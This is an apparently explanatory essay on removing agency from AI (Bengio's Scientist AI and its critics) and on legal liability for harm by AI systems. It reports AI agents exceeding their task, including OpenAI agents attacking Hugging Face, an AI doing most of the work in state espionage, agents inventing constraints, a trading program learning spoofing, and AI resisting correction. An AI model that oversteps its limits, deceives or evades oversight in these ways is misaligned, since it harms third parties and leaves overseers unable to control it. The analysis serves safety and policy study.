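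These measures could stop many outsiders, but Urbina and his colleagues owned their software. An owner who wants to cause harm can remove the guardrail, and an honest predictor would then answer their questions.

The second case involves an AI agent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. The hostile aim came from the operators, and nothing in the report suggests that Claude had one of its own.

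Removing agency would have made a difference here. If software does 90% of the work, the same staff can run ten operations in the time one used to take. With a system that only answered questions, the attackers would have had to carry out the attacks themselves or build a program to do it. An AI without agency would make some kinds of misuse slower and more expensive. Removing agency would protect less where attackers lack knowledge, as might be the case with weapons.

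### Putting a predictor in a loop

People can also turn a predictor into an agent. Suppose someone wants a cheap flight and has a predictor that can only estimate probabilities. A short program could list ten possible actions, ask the predictor which is most likely to lead to a ticket under $300, carry out that action, report the result to the predictor and ask again. The predictor supplies the intelligence, the user the goal, and the program the ability to act. The whole system has agency in the thin sense even if no part of it does.

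The 2025 paper describes this possibility and warns that someone could do it by accident. It proposes blocking such use with the guardrail, laws and treaties. In later work, Bengio treats the loop as a way to build useful agents. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the way he had presented the idea was partly at fault, because companies want agents and a predictor without goals does not obviously help them. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a post introducing the interview, says he now believes the same honest predictor can power a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

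An advantage of building an agent this way is that its goal is in a program people can read, rather than hidden among billions of numbers in a neural network. The program can also use the predictor to check whether each step would hurt anyone. An agent built on an honest predictor could check how the dirty process would affect the river before choosing it, which the factory optimiser had no way to do because it counted only units.

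Someone still has to choose which harms the program checks for. If it checks for injuries to workers but not for pollution, the predictor's answers can all be honest and pollution can still kill the river. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge in the 2026 paper that deciding which harms to guard against is very difficult. Their proof also does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor, so the guarantee Bengio hopes to keep does not yet apply to the product that companies want.

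Some critics think Bengio's design could still lead to an agent, even without a loop. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a user who asks how to cure cancer. The answer might be a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to find the cure. An honest system should be able to explain the risks of that step, but a user in a hurry might not ask about them.

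*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. Bengio already requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, but the paper also argues that if the trusted system is just as capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted one. One reason might be that the untrusted system is an agent that can act, while the guardrail only judges. An agent built on the trusted predictor would weaken that reason.

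### Whether skill brings wanting with it

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raised a deeper difficulty in a 2023 post. He argued that the ability to carry out long, difficult tasks goes together with wanting things "in the behaviorist sense", which amounts to agency in the thin sense.

A simple calculation shows why the two might go together. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each has a 5% chance of running into an unexpected obstacle. A system that gives up at the first obstacle finishes the task with probability

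0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

A system that gets round nine obstacles out of ten fails at only 0.5% of the steps, so it finishes all 100 with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Developers who keep whichever system finishes more often will therefore end up with one that gets round obstacles, even if they never set out to build a persistent one. On a single-step task, the two systems succeed 95% and 99.5% of the time, so this selection favors persistence much less.

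In Soares's argument, the system could learn to steer towards something that merely went along with success in training, rather than towards what its developers want. The behavior of OpenAI's agents gives his argument some support, because training had rewarded persistence and the agents later applied it to a scorer that did not exist.

Bengio proposes giving the predictor no long tasks. It answers one question at a time and keeps no memory between questions, so training never rewards it for overcoming a series of obstacles. It doesn't have to play chess to predict that a player will win. A separate program or a person does any searching or experiments that a job requires.

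This answer works for the predictor but not for the whole system. Some questions are long tasks. Proving a hard theorem, for example, may take thousands of steps, many of them false starts, and something has to select which idea to try next. In LawZero's current design, a component called the generator does this. LawZero accepts that the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, and relies on the neutral predictor to check them.

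Soares's argument may well apply to the generator, and it applies to any agent that uses the predictor to finish long tasks. If the argument is right, any AI system that completes such tasks must include something that steers. Bengio can still hope to confine the steering to a part that people can inspect and a trusted predictor can check. The remaining disagreement is about whether the predictor would stay neutral as it became more capable. A predictor with a hidden goal could approve the generator's worst ideas, and LawZero's mathematical argument makes this unlikely only if its assumptions about training hold.

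### Automated companies with no single culprit

The third objection concerns what many systems do together. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a future in which companies gradually automate their management. The automated companies work faster and trade more and more with one another. Each serves its customers, many of which are other automated companies. People notice that the economy is no longer serving them, but by then they don't understand it well enough to stop it safely. Eventually the companies use up things people need to live, such as farmland and clean water.

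No company in this story wants to harm people. Stopping any one company from automating would not help, because a competitor would take its customers. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because the outcome does not depend on which agent fills which role. It is an extreme form of Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thought the story required AI systems that were not really trying to help the people they worked for. Shareholders don't want to run out of water, so a manager that served them well would warn them and help them agree on limits.

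Christiano also argued that looking after people would be a small handicap in the competition. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while some reinvest 95% and spend the rest on human needs. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the first group has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown

10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900-fold

The more considerate companies lose about 31% of their relative size, but are still enormous.

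This reply weakens the claim that competition must crowd people out, but it is less reassuring when the damage falls on everyone. A company that pollutes a shared river keeps all the profit and suffers only a little of the harm, so its owners may want it to keep polluting even if they would vote for a ban on pollution. They would need a government that could enforce the ban.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, asks whether people would still have such a government. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people, as companies depend on workers and governments on taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them. A government funded mostly by taxes on wages has to keep its workers reasonably content, but one funded by taxes on automated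 companies could neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich states have done. People who lose influence in one area could also find it harder to keep in another, for example if the automated companies spend their wealth on lobbying.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a danger that does not require any AI system to seize power or deceive anyone. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to inspire Bengio's division of agency into three parts. The paper describes what could happen, and people might respond by taxing automated companies or keeping certain decisions for themselves. But removing goals from each system would not remove the danger, because predictors without goals could still replace human analysts in large numbers.

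Bengio has only a partial answer. In the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors say that competition drives companies and countries towards more autonomous AI, and that the only solution is global coordination. They hope coordination will be easier if people can get many of the benefits from a safer system. The guardrail could also check for a dangerous concentration of wealth or power. But it evaluates one answer at a time, and a single company's decision to replace its accountants hardly changes the risk. The 2026 paper does not cover groups of predictors that affect one another.

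### What removing agency would change

The proposal would help most with the risk that AI systems resist the people trying to correct them. A predictor with no stake in the outcome has no reason to disable its off switch or behave better in tests than in use. These risks grow as AI becomes more capable, because a better planner is also better at avoiding correction. Bengio expects Scientist AI to become both more accurate and safer with more computing power. If he is right, the proposal would be very valuable even if every other risk stayed the same.

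Misuse would become harder when attackers rely on AI to do the work, as the spies did, but much less so when they only need an answer. The 2026 paper excludes harm from honest errors caused by too little data or computing power, so a hospital could still injure patients by acting on a wrong prediction. Harm from many systems acting together would also remain, though it might develop more slowly if people had to carry out each decision.

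These gains also depend on people using predictors in place of agents. *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists safe and useful AI*, a response to an early version of the idea, points out that the proposal does not solve the political problem of getting companies and countries to keep to safer designs. Critics quoted in the introduction to Wiblin's interview say that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are advancing quickly and are so expensive to match. A guardrail could still reduce the danger from other companies' agents, but only if those companies chose to install it or a law required them to.

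## How the law treats harm without intent

Bengio's design would remove an AI system's goals before anyone uses it, but courts have to deal with systems already in use. They have long experience with harm done by things that cannot form a guilty intention. If a dog bites a child and its owner knew it was dangerous, the owner usually has to pay damages, regardless of what the dog wanted. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) uses animals to show that the law can manage a risk without deciding whether its source has a mind.

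Intent matters a great deal in some parts of the law and hardly at all in others. An AI system can therefore comply with one rule and still cost its owner millions under another.

### One trading program under three rules

Suppose a firm uses a program to sell wheat futures, which are contracts to deliver wheat later at a price agreed now. Training rewards the program for the money it brings in. It learns by trial and error to place large buy orders just before it sells. Other traders take these orders as a sign of demand and offer more, so the program sells at a higher price and then cancels its buy orders.

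The trick usually adds $50,000 to a day's sales. But one time in 50, somebody accepts the buy orders before the program can cancel them, and the firm loses $500,000 instead. The average gain is

0.98 × $50,000 − 0.02 × $500,000 = $39,000

so training strengthens the habit, although nobody at the firm asked for it. The finance professor Wei Jiang, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, reports that learning programs in simulated markets have discovered the same trick.

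Traders call this spoofing. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through, so there is no offence without intent. The firm's staff did not know about the orders and cannot have intended to cancel them, and a court cannot convict a program, so a prosecutor may have nobody to charge. But if a manager sees that the program cancels nearly all its large buy orders and leaves it running because the profits are good, the prosecutor could argue that the manager intended the cancellations.

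Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, whatever the person intended. One well-known test, from the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the program costs other traders $5 million, an average loss of $500,000 a year. If a filter that blocks the trick costs $50,000 a year, a firm that doesn't use it is negligent. If the only filter that works costs $2 million, the firm can reasonably do without it, and the other traders bear their own losses.

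Under strict liability, the firm pays no matter how careful it was, so it would owe the $5 million in both cases. The traders would still have to prove that the program caused their losses. Even then, the firm wouldn't buy the $2 million filter, because paying for the harm is cheaper on average. But it would have a reason to look for a cheaper filter or stop using the program.

The example simplifies the law. Strict liability mostly covers things like defective products and dangerous animals, and many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The program is equally dangerous under all three rules, which differ in who pays for the harm and how much reason the firm has to prevent it.

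### Judging the people behind the program

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold the people who build and use AI to objective standards. Such standards compare what people did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what they were thinking. Ayres and Balkin compare an AI program to a legal agent, someone who acts on another's behalf. Companies are legally responsible for their agents, and they argue that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

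In the trading case, a court would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care to prevent the cancellations, and would no longer look for somebody who intended them.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law does not already judge everyone this way. Rules that require a guilty state of mind exist partly to protect human freedom. If prosecutors could convict people for statements they did not realise were threatening, others might keep quiet for fear of being misunderstood. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

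Fear of liability can still lead a company to withdraw a useful product. Ayres and Balkin would therefore require reasonable precautions rather than perfect results. For example, an AI company accused of copying could defend itself by showing that it had installed filters to stop its model from reproducing long passages of its training material.

A 2023 US Senate bill, which did not pass, would have applied a similar idea to securities trading. It would have held firms strictly liable, without proof of a guilty state of mind, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. That exception made the standard closer to negligence than to true strict liability.

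### Treating some machine conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay would keep intent as a legal concept and let courts apply it to some of what AI systems do. They argue that courts have never needed direct access to anyone's thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed away his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have convinced a reasonable buyer that he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes, although a company has no mind. On this view, a court that finds intent is treating the party as if it had a certain state of mind, with legal consequences, and should do so where that serves the purpose of the rule.

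They propose that courts weigh five factors:

- how far the system chooses its own methods without a person in control
- whether it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard it is to explain its behaviour afterwards
- how risky the setting is, for example because the users are children

The first two factors amount to agency in the thin sense, and the last concerns deployment. Knight Capital's Power Peg would barely qualify, since it could only repeat the same action. The spoofing program would qualify more clearly, and OpenAI's agents more clearly still.

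Two experiments support the claim that current systems behave in these ways. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server while the test environment kept breaking things, for example by removing software it needed. In 50 attempts, the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to an easier goal and rarely just repeated a command that had failed. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

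This evidence is thin. An agent that changed its goal 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of never doing so in 50 attempts. Claude Code also designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a good reason for other researchers to repeat the work.

They would not use intent to convict a program of a crime, because nobody can meaningfully punish a program. They would look instead for recklessness, which means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. A firm might be reckless if it knows that trading programs learn to spoof and releases one without safeguards. If it deliberately avoids testing the program, a court may treat it as having known of the risk. But spoofing requires intent, so a firm that was only reckless would still escape that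 charge. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislators could create new offences of endangering people through badly controlled AI.

They also oppose making AI systems legal persons, partly because this could shift blame away from the people in control. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), adds a historical reason for caution. A company, a Hindu idol or a river can be a legal person because it has human officeholders who act for it and whom a court can question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may act without any identifiable person in that role.

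### How far the two proposals disagree

Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that programs cannot have intentions because they have no minds. This is a little unfair, because although Ayres and Balkin say that current programs lack intentions, they would have the law presume, "where necessary", that programs intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. Both proposals make people pay and do not punish the machine.

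The remaining disagreement is about how much the program's own behaviour should count. Suppose the trading firm took every reasonable precaution and the program learned to spoof anyway. Under Ayres and Balkin's substitute for intent, the firm has met the standard and would probably not be liable, although their comparison with a company's liability for its agents suggests that it would be. Gervais and Nay would let a court in a civil case treat the orders as intentional and attribute them to the firm, much as an employer is liable for an employee's fraud.

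The first approach is simpler, because a court does not have to classify the program's behaviour. The second deals better with a careful firm that profits from its program's deceit. But Gervais and Nay do not say how much weight each factor should get, so a firm would struggle to predict the result. They think their approach would stop companies from using a system's autonomy as an excuse. Some critics of the word "rogue", however, fear that talk of machine agency gives companies that excuse.

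In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the company behind a chatbot he had become attached to. According to the complaint, the chatbot encouraged long conversations and failed to direct him to help when he wrote about suicide. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for creative expression and that its output was protected speech. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let the case continue. The ruling came before any trial, so it did not establish that the chatbot caused the death.

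Gervais and Nay approve of the ruling because the court examined the chatbot's design and its foreseeable effects on users, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. They argue that when a company designs a chatbot to seem caring and keep people talking, the design is working as planned if a user becomes emotionally dependent on it. A court could therefore treat the chatbot's influence as intentional even if nobody wanted to harm the boy.

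Ayres and Balkin do not discuss such a death. Their closest example is a chatbot that falsely accuses a real person of crimes, which they compare to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. They say anyone who offers an AI program to the public must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. In a case like *Garcia*, that would probably mean asking whether the company had tested the chatbot with young users in mind and given it a way to respond to talk of suicide.

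Both approaches would probably let the claim go ahead, but the size of the award might differ, since a court can more easily add punitive damages when it finds an intentional wrong.

### Companies that blame their software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was, as Better Markets recounts, "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". The quoted words are the tribunal's summary of Air Canada's position. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could buy his ticket first and apply later for a discount for people travelling after a death in the family.

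A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded a customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The claim was for negligence, so the customer did not have to show that the airline or its chatbot meant to mislead him. The decision does not bind other courts.

California has since put a similar principle into statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have reached this conclusion anyway. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*.

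AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that somebody else was partly to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. The last argument may partly restore the barred defense. The wheat firm, for example, could still say that no reasonable firm would have expected its program to learn to spoof. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), that courts may struggle with foreseeability when systems behave in ways their developers cannot predict.

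*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. This seems right for the trading program. The firm may not have predicted the trick with the buy orders, but it could have predicted that a program rewarded only for making money would find some way to do so that hurt other people.

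### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that companies first sell or put into service after 9 December 2026.

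Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a company that builds a product that can learn to act in ways nobody predicted is still meant to be liable for any harm that results. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability just because a defect appeared after the sale, if the defect comes from software it still controls.

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which can be very hard with a complex AI system. Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, they must also presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person shows is likely. The company may try to rebut these presumptions. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to show that an AI system caused a loss, but withdrew it.

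The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data they do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the other wheat traders could not use it. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI either, because Hugging Face is a company.

The parents of a child who died after using a chatbot might be able to claim compensation under the directive. It takes account of foreseeable behaviour by children, and a warning label does not excuse a defective design. However, the directive does not treat information as a product, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's replies are information or the behaviour of the software.

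Each member state has to write these rules into its own law by 9 December, and many were late in starting. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania were among the countries that had published draft bills by June. In mid-2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reported that Austria and Bulgaria were still preparing drafts, and that Estonia expected to send a proposal to parliament in September. It reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely mostly on the old national law, because a directive does not normally let one private party sue another until the state has written it into national law.

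According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the countries that have published drafts also disagree on some points, including whether a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

### Harm that nobody could have foreseen

That disagreement reflects the common objection that strict liability can fall on people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a small company builds a homework assistant on a larger company's model, and the model has a flaw that no known test could find. If the assistant injures a child, the child's family could claim the full amount from the small company.

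By default, the directive excuses a manufacturer that proves the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but member states may remove this excuse. The child's family bears the loss where the excuse applies and the company bears it where it doesn't, though neither is at fault. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside any business.

Supporters of strict liability reply that a company can spread the cost. If a product has a million customers and each has a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $5 million injury, the company can expect to pay about $5 million a year, or $5 per customer. It can add this to the price or buy insurance without foreseeing who will get hurt or how. This works well when injuries are independent, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could injure thousands of people in the same week, and the company and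 its insurer might both be unable to pay.

### Harm too large to repay

Compensation also comes after the harm. This is tolerable for a lost fare, but money cannot undo a death, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to sue or be sued.

The threat of having to pay for harm deters a company much less when the harm could exceed the company's wealth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average harm is $1 billion a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth its cost to society. But the company cannot lose more than its $10 billion, so its own average loss is only $10 million a year, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

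Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds. Insurance could help prevent harm as well as compensate for it, if insurers refused to cover companies without proper safeguards. But insurers also have limited money, and liability is a poor remedy for losses like those of the 2008 financial crisis, which no single party caused.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. If this worked, it would prevent harm instead of compensating for it afterwards. It would be hard to achieve, since some of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. Controls like those the SEC requires of brokers also apply before harm occurs, and they do not depend on the program obeying the law.

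### Offences that need intent

A standard of care cannot replace intent in every offence. Someone who takes another traveller's suitcase at an airport by mistake does the same thing, up to that point, as someone who steals it. If the law ignored intent, it would have to punish both or neither. An attempted fraud may leave nobody poorer, so a rule based on outcomes could miss it.

Spoofing is also hard to define by its outward form. Honest traders often cancel orders, for instance when the price moves, so a ban on cancelling would stop much ordinary trading. Jiang's post on CLS Blue Sky Blog raises a similar problem with price-fixing. Competition law often depends on finding an agreement between companies, but programs trained on similar data might all learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

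Investigators can run copies of a trading program in a simulated market and change one detail at a time, which is impossible with a human trader. Suppose the program places large buy orders in 80% of runs when it has wheat to sell, but in only 1% when it has none. The buy orders evidently serve the sale, and this would be good evidence of intent in the as-if sense. The test resembles the experiment in which AI graders changed their answers when researchers reversed the stated consequences. The result would help a regulator argue in a civil case against the firm that the orders were spoofing. A criminal court would still need evidence of what the firm's staff knew and wanted.
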